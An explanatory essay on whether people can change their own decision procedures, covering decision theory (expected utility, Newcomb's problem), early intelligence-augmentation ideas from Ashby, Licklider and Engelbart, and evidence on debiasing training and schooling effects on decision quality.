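# Changing One's Own Decision Procedure: Training, Tools and Self-Modification

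## What a decision procedure is and what counts as changing it

A decision procedure is whatever turns a person's information and aims into choices. It includes habits, rules of thumb, rough calculations and gut feelings, along with the notebooks and machines that people rely on. Most people try to improve theirs at some point, for example by taking a statistics course, consulting software, drinking coffee or signing a contract that will be expensive to break if their resolve weakens. Psychologists and economists study whether such efforts work and how long the effects last. Decision theorists, the philosophers and mathematicians who study which choices are rational, ask whether an agent that could pick its own rule for choosing would keep the one it has.

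Both inquiries depend on what counts as changing a decision procedure. Someone who starts choosing differently may have changed the procedure, or may only have better information to put into it. A contributor writing as taw drew a similar distinction in *Evolved Bayesians will be biased*, posted in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. taw imagined Bayesians, creatures that hold degrees of belief and revise them roughly by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. They use procedure A to estimate what the world is like and procedure D to make decisions from those estimates. They notice their own biases and get quite good at repairing A, but "they have no way of changing their D". Because evolution fitted the faults of each procedure to the faults of the other, their decisions get worse. taw thought humans might be a lot like that.

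One commenter rejected the premise, writing that "Humans can effectively change the decision theory they use" by educating themselves, modifying themselves, and using machines and computers to process their sensory input and motor output. The commenter called this intelligence augmentation, which means any improvement in a person's ability to think and decide through training, tools or changes to the body. The commenter concluded that taw's title was misleading.

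The comment is a few sentences long and gives no evidence. It also groups together things that act at different stages. A hearing aid alters what reaches A, and power steering acts after D has finished, so on taw's division neither changes D. The part of the comment about machines therefore answers taw only if "decision theory" means the whole path from the senses to the muscles. Education and self-modification might change D, depending on what they alter.

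### From information to action

Suppose Ruth has a meeting across town at nine and can drive or take the train. Her input is the sky outside, a traffic bulletin on the radio, and her memory of last week's drive. From that she forms an estimate of how likely the road is to jam. She also has a valuation of the possible outcomes, which covers how much she minds arriving late and how much she likes having the car. She uses a choice rule to get from the estimate and the valuation to one of the two options. The rule might be to weigh everything up, to avoid the worst that could happen, or to do whatever she did yesterday. The last step is execution, which can fail even when the other steps work. For example, Ruth might decide on the train and then drive out of habit.

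taw's A is Ruth's estimate, and D is more or less everything after it. Several people in the thread under *Evolved Bayesians will be biased* found D too coarse. One proposed splitting it into a statement of what the agent values and a goal-seeking part, so that a person could have nothing wrong with their aims and still pursue them badly. The example was akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. Another described D as a fairly stable set of values plus an error that varies with time and mood, and thought this explained why people so often choose things that they later say, honestly, they never wanted.

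Another commenter doubted that A and D can be separated, since they seemed "deeply correlated" and study, planning and practice could change either. The objection has some merit. Ruth's dread of being late may well affect how likely she thinks a jam is, and no one has shown that the brain keeps the two in separate places. But the five parts only have to work as a description. They're useful if we can hold four fixed and ask what happens when the fifth changes, which is easy when they have numbers attached.

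### Expected utility

Ruth's credence in a jam is her degree of belief that there will be one, expressed as a probability. Say it is 0.3. Her utilities are numbers for how much she values each outcome. Driving on a clear road is worth 10 to her, and driving into a jam and missing the start of the meeting is worth −20. The train is slower and more crowded, but it gets her there on time whatever the road is doing, and she values that at 4. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

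EU(drive) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 7 − 6 = 1

EU(train) = 4

If Ruth's choice rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility, she takes the train. At a credence of 0.2, driving would also have an expected utility of 4, so she would be indifferent. Below 0.2, she would drive.

Nothing Ruth does affects the road. In many decisions the act does affect the outcome, and leaving that out produces bad reasoning. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* concerns a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely. The calculation has to use the probability of passing *if he studies*:

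EU(study) = P(pass if study) × U(study and pass) + P(fail if study) × U(study and fail)

Suppose passing is worth 100 to him, studying itself is worth −10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.9. Then studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

The word "if" can be read evidentially or causally. Probability theory offers the evidential reading, conditional probability, which here is the probability that the student studies and passes divided by the probability that he studies. But one event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads next time, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probabilities, which amounts to choosing the act that would be the best news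 about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the causal reading, which amounts to choosing the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. The two theories agree about the student, since studying is good news about the exam precisely because it helps him pass.

### Newcomb's problem

They disagree in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take just the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

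| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100 and utility is measured in dollars. A follower of EDT asks what each act would be evidence of. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that it isn't, so its expected utility is only 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

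A follower of CDT points out that the choice can't change the earlier forecast, so the probability *q* that the million is already there is the same whichever act the agent performs. The expected value of taking one box is *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Each column of the table shows the same difference.

The usual complaint against causal decision theory (CDT) is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer than people who take both. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that anyone who won the million would have had another thousand if they had taken both boxes. Neither side has persuaded the other.

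Nobody meets such predictors, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has more familiar cases with the same structure. In one, two people who can't communicate must each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If they also think alike and know it, each one's cooperation is good evidence of the other's but doesn't cause it, so EDT favours cooperating and CDT favours refusing. The problem requires only an inferior act that correlates with a good state of affairs without causing it.

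### The standard and the steps

Ruth doesn't do any of this arithmetic, because she would miss the train before she had put a number on how much she minds being late. She probably has a habit, such as taking the train when it rains and the car when it doesn't, and it may serve her well. Judging whether it does requires a standard, for instance that the better option is the one with the higher expected utility. The standard that makes a choice right is called a criterion, and the steps by which someone reaches a choice are called a procedure. A procedure can be very different from the criterion used to judge it.

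taw's creatures are an extreme case. They lack the resources for exact calculation and get by on heuristics, yet taw stipulated that in every situation of their ancestral environment they choose exactly as an ideal reasoner would. They meet the criterion perfectly, by steps that bear little resemblance to it. When they move to a new environment the same steps start to miss.

The *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online primer, divides the field into three parts. Normative decision theory concerns what an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would choose, descriptive theory concerns what real people choose, and prescriptive theory concerns how real people, despite their limits, could choose better by the normative standard. A criterion belongs to the normative part. Someone trying to change their own procedure is doing prescriptive work, and can do much of it without revising their criterion.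 Ruth, for example, could replace her habit about rain with a habit of checking the traffic and still count the same choices as good.

This helps clarify the commenter's phrase about the decision theory people "use". Strictly speaking, hardly anyone uses a decision theory. People have procedures, which a theory fits well or badly. The sensible reading of the claim is that people can change their procedure until its choices fit a different criterion. That requires much more than changing it so that its choices do better by the criterion they already hold.

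Newcomb's problem is another case in which criterion and procedure can differ. A causal decision theorist can hold that taking both boxes is the rational act, but that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take only one, since the predictor will foresee the disposition and fill that box. Both recommendations apply the same criterion, the first to a choice already in front of the agent and the second to the earlier choice of what procedure to have.

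### Three ways to come to choose differently

Suppose that a year later, Ruth drives on mornings when she would once have taken the train. Someone watching her can't tell from that alone what has changed.

Ruth may have better input. A new traffic service reports that today's road is quiet, so her credence in a jam drops to 0.1. The expected value of driving is now 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, against 4 for the train. Her way of choosing hasn't changed, since she would also have driven last year if she had received the same report.

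Or she may have become more skilled at applying the rule she already had. Say her diary of her drives shows a jam on one morning in ten. Last year one horrible morning stuck in her mind, and she put the chance of a jam at a half. Since then she has learned to count the jams in her diary before she estimates. She has the same diary, aims and rule as before, but she gets a different answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this sort of error because it treats expected utility as a norm, so a person may mistakenly value a bet at more or less than its expected utility warrants.

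The remaining possibility is that she has a different rule or different values. Perhaps she used to choose by the worst case. The worst outcome is −20 for driving and 4 for the train, so she took the train however small the chance of a jam. If she now goes by expected utility, she drives when her credence in a jam is 0.1. Or perhaps her job has changed and lateness matters much less, so that a jam has a utility of −2 instead of −20. Then she drives even at her old credence of 0.3, since the expected utility of driving is 7 − 0.6 = 6.4. Rules and values belong together because in both cases she departs from her old choices without correcting any mistake in them.

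A change of values is also the hardest kind to reason about beforehand. Zimmerman (2020) asks what a rational person should do when a decision will alter the beliefs and desires she uses to make it. Weighing advantages and disadvantages ordinarily assumes some set of desires, but here she must choose between the desires she has now and those she will have afterward.

To find out which change has taken place, we can ask whether Ruth would now choose differently on the same information. If she wouldn't, only her input has changed. If she would, her skill, her rule or her values have changed, and we can narrow this down by imagining that we showed last year's Ruth the new calculation. If she would have agreed that she had miscounted, her skill has changed. If she would have followed every step and still taken the train, her rule or her values have changed. This test is less clear for real people,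 because many never had a definite rule, which makes learning to apply expected utility hard to distinguish from adopting it.

It also matters whether the difference lasts once the tool is gone. If Ruth's phone doesn't just report the traffic but also estimates the odds, weighs punctuality against comfort, and displays "take the car", then as long as she obeys it, she chooses differently given the same sky and the same radio bulletin. By the earlier test, the procedure has changed. But when the battery dies, she chooses as she did before, because the new procedure belonged to Ruth and the phone together, and Ruth herself hadn't changed. For someone who always carries a charged phone, the combined procedure may be all that matters. Still, evidence that people decide better with a tool is not evidence that the tool has taught them anything, though the two are easily confused.

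The commenter's means of change differ in which parts of Ruth they affect. Machines that process sensory information give her better input, and machines that process her movements improve her execution, but both can leave her choice rule unchanged. Education could change almost anything, from which facts she knows to what she wants. "Modify themselves" could mean any change until someone specifies which part is modified and how.

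### Amplifier, partner, system

The idea that people might deliberately increase their powers of decision was more than half a century old when the commenter invoked it. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, W. Ross Ashby (1956), a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), began with muscle power. He pointed out that the Romans could not have solved their heaviest engineering problems by breeding stronger slaves. The solution was to use power from outside the body, and a modern workman, whose muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, can use a thousand horsepower on the job.

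Ashby thought a machine could amplify intelligence by amplifying selection, the ability to throw away wrong answers. Producing answers is easy. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given thirteen-symbol equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might write the same equation, but would write false ones just as readily and be unable to throw them away.

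The amount of selection can grow if it happens in two stages. Ashby imagined needing a plumber and knowing of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection, a bit being the information in a choice between two equally likely options. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby wanted to treat social problems the same way. People would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and no family living on less than £500 a year, and a machine would search for an arrangement of society that stayed stable under them.

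His working example, the Homeostat, was much simpler. Whenever the needles on its four interacting boxes strayed from the centre, it tried new settings, out of about 300,000 random combinations, until the needles settled. This shows that a machine can find a setting its designer didn't specify, but not that the method would scale to an economy. In the telephone example, the secretary can select so well only because somebody has already compiled a directory. Still, in Ruth's terms, the person keeps the valuation and hands over the search for an option that satisfies it.

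J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, divided the work along similar lines in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), but wanted a much closer partnership. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Where the data allowed it, computers would also act as a "decision-theory" machine, making elementary evaluations of proposed actions. He based his case partly on a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case, he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating comparable figures, and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

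This is a sample of one, and Licklider admitted that it was inadequate. His more interesting observation was that clerical feasibility had, to an embarrassing extent, determined which problems he attempted. If he was right, a machine that only fetches and plots data can change a person's decisions by changing which options seem worth considering in the first place. None of the five parts of Ruth's decision quite covers this, because her two options were already set.

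Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart studied the person and the equipment as a single system. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) aimed to make people better able to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to, and solve it. He pictured an architect at a screen, trying out a building on a steep site while the computer works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Like the commenter in 2009, he described a person as taking in information through limited sensory channels, processing it, and acting on the world through limited motor channels. He said that a culture adds artefacts, language, methodology and training, and he called the whole the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained.

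Engelbart adopted Ashby's idea of amplified intelligence but attributed that intelligence to the system as a whole. He did not plan to raise anyone's native intelligence. The person inside the system has the same basic capacities as before, so by design much of the gain is lost when the tool is gone.

Engelbart also tested what happens when a tool gets worse. He and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. Their writing was slower and less precise, they had to write larger to hurry, and writing the passage twice tired the arm. He speculated that a civilisation with no handier writing tool would have kept different records, organised its commerce differently and reasoned less on paper. The experiment supports only the claim about handwriting, but he also described how a tool could have wider effects. He imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts at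 the sweep of a stylus. It would speed up execution, but a writer who can easily rearrange text can also set thoughts down in any order and sort them out later, and may come to plan in ways that were impractical before. A change to a basic skill can spread to the methods by which a person organises everything else, so it is hard to divide tools into those that change the decision procedure and those that don't.

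Artifacts, language and methodology help only someone who has learned to use them, so Engelbart also lists training, the conditioning that brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they work. He thought training had to proceed in small steps, each building on the last. A person from a world without cars can't simply get in one and drive through traffic, but a well-organised course of lessons can teach them to.

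## How training and schooling change reasoning

Engelbart's learner driver practises on the kind of road she will later drive on, but students in a reasoning course can't rehearse every decision they will face. The course is therefore worth little unless they use what they learned, without a reminder, on problems that look nothing like the exercises. In psychology, transfer is the use of a trained skill on unlike tasks or in unlike settings, and retention is what remains of the skill after a delay.

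Most of the research concerns cognitive biases, which are errors that depart from facts, logic or statistics in a predictable direction. Ruth made one when a single horrible morning in traffic led her to think jams were far more common than her diary showed. Early attempts to train people out of such errors, known as debiasing, had poor results. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of expertise that didn't carry over beyond the area where people had learned it. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors switch between equivalent treatments when given death rates instead of survival rates, just as untrained patients do.

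### An hour with a missing neighbour

Morewedge and colleagues tested *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, a computer game that a US intelligence research agency funded because the biases it targets affect intelligence analysts. The player looks for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime. The game takes about an hour and covers three biases. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already thinks. The fundamental attribution error is explaining what people do by their character and neglecting their situation. The bias blind spot is believing oneself less biased than other people.

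Each of the game's three levels follows the same routine. During the story, players make judgements on little evidence, in situations designed to bring out the biases. In the review that follows, experts define each bias and give examples. Players estimate how biased they have been, and then see how biased they actually were. Finally, they work through practice problems and get immediate feedback.

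In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) describe one of the game's exercises, about a cake that turned out well when the baker used margarine, honey and brown wheat flour in place of the usual ingredients. The game teaches the player to test whether the honey was responsible by taking it out, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the cake is still good. A tempting alternative is to keep the honey and change the rest.

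Morewedge and colleagues compared the game with a half-hour video in which a narrator explained the same biases and actors committed them. The video gave advice on avoiding the biases but no practice or feedback. A second experiment used a new game and a new video about three other biases: anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number or fact one encounters), representativeness (judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case) and projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does).

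The researchers recruited 278 people in Pittsburgh for the first experiment and 269 for the second, and randomly assigned them to play the game or watch the video. Everyone took a test of bias beforehand and another immediately afterwards. A third test followed online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second, and about 190 people in each experiment finished it. Scores ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all biased answers).

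| | Fall in bias score straight after training | Fall at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

These effects are large for so little teaching. The first game lowered bias by 1.68 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) immediately afterward and by 1.11 after eight weeks. The first video lowered it by 0.69 and 0.66 at the same points.

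People who had watched the video were better at recognising and naming biases straight after training than people who had played the game, but they committed more biases. In the first experiment, the video group scored 69 out of 100 on knowledge of the biases and the game group scored 59. Evidently someone can learn what confirmation bias is without learning to avoid it. Practice and feedback may explain why the game group committed fewer biases, though the two kinds of training also differed in length and content.

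The study had no untrained group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from taking three similar tests. The researchers tested six forms of confirmation bias but taught only three in the game. Eight weeks later, players had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the untaught forms and by only 0.24 on the taught ones. Morewedge and colleagues read the improvement on untaught forms as evidence that the lesson generalised. It may have, but practice at taking the test would also help with the untaught forms.

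A later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues measured the practice effect by showing some participants a video unrelated to bias. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) report in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* that those participants were also less biased eight weeks later, but improved less than people who had played a debiasing game. So practice accounts for some of the gain, but probably not most of it. Korteling and colleagues also discard Morewedge and colleagues' results for anchoring, because answers to the questions meant to measure it were barely consistent with one another.

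### The average over 54 trials

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) gives a more modest estimate. It found 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. Of these trials, 41 could be combined to estimate the effect on how often people commit biases, which was g = 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

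The statistic g is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.26 is a difference of about 5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better than about 60 per cent of untrained students, compared with 50 per cent if training had no effect. At the ends of the interval, the 60 per cent would become 56 or 65 per cent.

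This 0.26 can't be compared directly with the 1.68 from *Missing*, so the game isn't necessarily six times as good as the average course. Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, so the 1.68 includes any gain from practice at the test. The trials in the meta-analysis compared trained people with a control group, which removes most of that gain.

Even 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. They question how deep the learning goes and whether it carries over beyond the classroom, because most trials tested people on the kind of task they had just practised.

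Training reduced some biases more than others. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the review, the reviewers say that games worked better than lectures, that overconfidence responded well to feedback, and that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge". Swaryandini, in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind*, gives a plausible reason why overconfidence can be reduced: people go on thinking they are above-average drivers because no one tells them otherwise. The review also lists representativeness among the biases that are hard to reduce, although it fell the most in Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment. These differences are a reason to be wary of generalising from a single successful programme, or of treating "debiasing" as one treatment with one effect.

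### Does it last, and does it travel?

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies of retention and transfer. To be included, a study had to test people at least two weeks after training, or test transfer in a realistic setting where people did not know their bias was being measured. They screened 52 studies and kept 12. All 12 tested retention, over intervals of up to 12 weeks, and one also tested transfer.

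Retention looks fairly good within those limits. Most of the 12 studies found that a game still helped after a month or more, usually more than a video did. But 11 of them tested games or videos, largely aimed at the same six biases. Korteling and colleagues thought that only studies lasting a year or more could show whether the training has practical value. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* may now have the longest interval in this literature. It found that high-school students still fell for fewer causal illusions, or seeing a cause where there is none, six months after the lesson. The follow-up task had a new set-up and new content but the same underlying structure as the old one, so it tested only fairly limited transfer of the skill.

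Only the study by Sellier and colleagues met the review's standard for transfer. They offered *Missing* to graduate business students in Paris as free training in managerial decision-making, and the students booked sessions over a 20-day period. At some point, each student was also given an unannounced exercise in an ordinary class taught by other staff. In the exercise, which is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The pay-offs seem to favour racing. One chart shows engine failures at different temperatures, and another shows races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine will almost certainly fail at that day's low temperature.

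Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had trained by playing the game before they met the case, and 108 hadn't. Of the trained students, 58.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of the untrained students. The effect may fade with time. Of the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2 per cent raced, compared with 56.8 per cent of those who had trained within the previous 11 days. But a difference that size between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

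In the abstract, Sellier and colleagues wrote that trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior option. The manuscript that the journal accepted, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, has the same number. Yet the copy of the abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science's website now has 19 per cent. The arithmetic supports the lower figure:

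72.2 − 58.8 = 13.4 percentage points

13.4 ÷ 72.2 = 0.186, or about 19 per cent

There is no obvious way to get 29 per cent from the article's results for this decision. A mix-up between odds and probabilities doesn't explain it, for example, because the odds of racing fell by 45 per cent. The figure looks like a mistake that someone later corrected, but Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) still repeat it in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*.

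The figure of about 19 per cent is the proportional drop in the share of students who chose to race. Korteling and colleagues reported the figure correctly but misread it as the share of students who showed transfer, which they called low. Roughly 13 in every 100 students chose differently from what the untrained group's behaviour would predict, though it is impossible to identify which students they were.

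A more serious worry is that the students picked their own sessions, so the more careful ones may have booked early and would have withdrawn from the race anyway. The trained group did score a little higher on a short test of whether people stop to reflect before answering, which could be due to the training or to a difference that existed from the start. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score, grades and admission-test scores, and the effect remained. They also compared just the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case. Of those who trained before it, 50 per cent chose to race, against 86 per cent of those who trained after it. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but with so few people the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 54 points.

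The students' written arguments are more puzzling. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07 for untrained students, but not clearly more arguments against it. They also didn't pay more attention to temperature, which is the reason racing is a mistake. The training may have made them less inclined to argue for the tempting option without making them better at spotting the pattern in the charts, or it may just have made them more cautious. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule out caution by showing that the students' confidence in their answers didn't account for the effect, but a person can be both confident and cautious. A second case, in which the tempting option was to withdraw and the data favoured racing, would have been a better check.

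Korteling and colleagues suspect that trainees learn a "trick", such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis whenever they notice they are testing one, without changing the underlying tendency. They think many biases come from how brains evolved and are built, so that no course could remove them. The late psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a founder of the field, was also doubtful. Sellier and colleagues quote him as saying in 2018 that for most people, "in the heat of argument, the rules go out the window".

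This may well be true of the brain, but a decision procedure consists of the steps a person actually goes through. Those steps have changed if someone learns a trick from a story about a missing neighbour and, weeks later, applies it unprompted to a problem about engines. However, the evidence for such a change comes from one choice, by students at one school, without random assignment.

### Statistical rules and forecasts

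Korteling and colleagues' count of one study leaves out an older line of research, because they excluded work on general reasoning that didn't target a named bias. The American psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues taught people statistical rules, above all the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are a better guide than small ones. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) telephoned students from a statistics course under the pretence of a survey about sport, so the students didn't know they were being tested on statistics. One question was why baseball's best newcomer of the year tends to do worse in his second season. The statistical answer is that an outstanding season usually includes some luck, and luck doesn't carry over. On some of the questions, students near the end of the course gave statistical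 answers more often than students near the start.

Fong and Nisbett (1991) measured how the effects of such training fade, in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*. They taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately after training, people applied the law about equally well in both areas. Two weeks later, they applied it less well in the area their examples had not come from, but still better than people with no training.

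An experiment by Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, supports the same conclusion. They trained people on ten biases by having them work out what different situations had in common, and tested them again four weeks later. According to Korteling and colleagues' summary, the only lasting improvement was on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring the size of a sample. These errors may be easier to fix because there is a definite rule to learn. By contrast, "consider the situation" is sound advice about judging other people, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give the situation.

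Forecasting is a tougher test of training because the answers aren't known in advance. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events over four years. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and revise their forecasts as news came in.

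*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than the controls in each year of a forecasting tournament. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 0.7 to an event that occurred scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better.

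The questions were real, and nobody knew the answers, not even the people who wrote the training, so there was no trick for passing the test. But the volunteers knew that someone was scoring them, and every question asked for a probability. Both constantly reminded them to use what they had learned, and people don't get such reminders in daily life.

### Measuring whether choices hang together

Bias tests and Brier scores need a right answer, but many decisions don't have one because the best choice depends on what the person wants. Economists therefore use a weaker standard. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), a person's decisions are of high quality only if there is some utility function that they all maximise, though it needn't be a sensible one.

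A person can fail with just two choices. Suppose Ruth has 20 tokens to spend on two accounts, and a coin toss decides which one pays out. On Monday, each dollar in the heads account costs one token and each dollar in the tails account costs two. On Tuesday, the prices are reversed.

| | Cost of $1 on heads | Cost of $1 on tails | Ruth's choice | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
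| Monday | 1 token | 2 tokens | $4 on heads, $8 on tails | 16 tokens |
| Tuesday | 2 tokens | 1 token | $8 on heads, $4 on tails | 16 tokens |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's combination and had four tokens left to buy more. Assuming she prefers more money to less, she must value Monday's combination above Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's combination with four tokens left, so by the same reasoning she must value Tuesday's above Monday's. Two combinations can't each have a higher utility than the other, so unless her preferences changed overnight, she can't have been maximising utility.

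The general rule, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, also forbids longer loops, such as choices that rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Afriat's index is a common measure of how badly a person breaks the rule. It is the fraction to which all the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. If Ruth had had only 16 tokens to spend each day, she could not have bought either combination with tokens to spare when she picked the other, so her index is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8.

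### Schooling in Malawi and England

Economists can use a measure like this to test whether ordinary schooling, which doesn't mention biases, makes people decide better. Comparing graduates with early school-leavers can't answer this, because the two groups already differed in many ways while both were still in school. Two studies avoided this problem and reached opposite results.

J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* describes an experiment that began in 2012. The researchers gave the girls in randomly chosen classrooms a year of school fees and a cash stipend, together worth about $70 per girl. Four years later, the girls made a series of choices between safer and riskier payments and between earlier and later ones. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, lists the axiom and Afriat's index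 as measures of rationality.

In England, a rise in the school-leaving age provided a natural experiment. From September 1972, pupils had to stay in school until 16 instead of 15, but only if they were born on or after 1 September 1957. People born shortly before and after that date otherwise had similar prospects. Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, surveyed 2,700 people born within three years of that date and had them make 25 choices involving risk, with real money at stake.

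| | Malawi | England |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A year of fees and a stipend | A compulsory extra year at school |
| Who took the tests | 2,812 girls who had been in 9th or 10th grade | 2,700 adults |
| Time until the tests | Four years | Decades |
| Effect on education | Better attendance and exam results, mainly in 9th grade | More schooling and more qualifications |
| Effect on decision quality | 9th graders up by 3.3 points on risk and 3.1 on time; 10th graders unchanged | None |

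The Malawian gains are modest, at about 4 per cent of the comparison group's scores, but they came four years after a single year of support. The improvement seems to be linked to schooling and not to the cash, which could have made choices steadier by easing poverty. The 10th graders got the same support but showed no gain in education or consistency. This argument relies on splitting the sample by grade, though, and a difference between subgroups can arise by chance.

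It is also unclear how much extra schooling the programme provided. J-PAL reports that 9th graders with support were 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass a national exam. But across both grades, the programme changed neither the drop-out rate nor the total years of schooling. If the effect came from years of schooling, it should have been larger in England, where the law did add to people's education and raised their incomes.

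The kind of pupil probably matters more. In Malawi, school fees start in 9th grade, the first year of secondary school, so the money helped girls who had already chosen to go on but might have had to stop. The English law affected teenagers who wanted to leave. *Education, Dietary Intakes and Exercise* shows that it kept them in school until 16 but made little difference to how many stayed until 17. Pupils may learn less from an extra year they were forced to take than from one they wanted and might have missed.

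Time may also explain the difference in results. The Malawian women took the tests a few years after leaving school, while the English participants had spent most of a working life making decisions about money. Over those years, the English participants who left school at 15 may have caught up. Nobody has followed the Malawian group for long enough to see whether the same happens there.

The null result in England does not rule out an effect. The law made no difference to pupils who would have stayed until 16 anyway, so their scores dilute any effect on the rest. If only the pupils who had to stay on improved, and by as much as those in Malawi, the improvement would be hard to detect in a comparison of everyone born before and after the cut-off. The two results fit the view that schooling can make choices more consistent, for at least a few years, among pupils who want schooling but lack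 it. They do not support the idea that another year of school reliably does so.

### Better estimates, steadier choices

Ruth could come to choose differently because she had better information, more skill at applying her old rule, or a new rule or new values. Almost all the changes in the debiasing trials were improvements in skill. A student who raced and then saw the two charts side by side would agree that she had overlooked something, and she would still want to win, as she did before the training.

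Nisbett's students learned a rule for forming estimates, which some of them may not have had before. The forecasters' habits of looking up how often similar things have happened and averaging several guesses are also rules for forming estimates. In taw's terms, these people repaired A, their procedure for working out what the world is like. The experiments did not study D, what they did with the answer.

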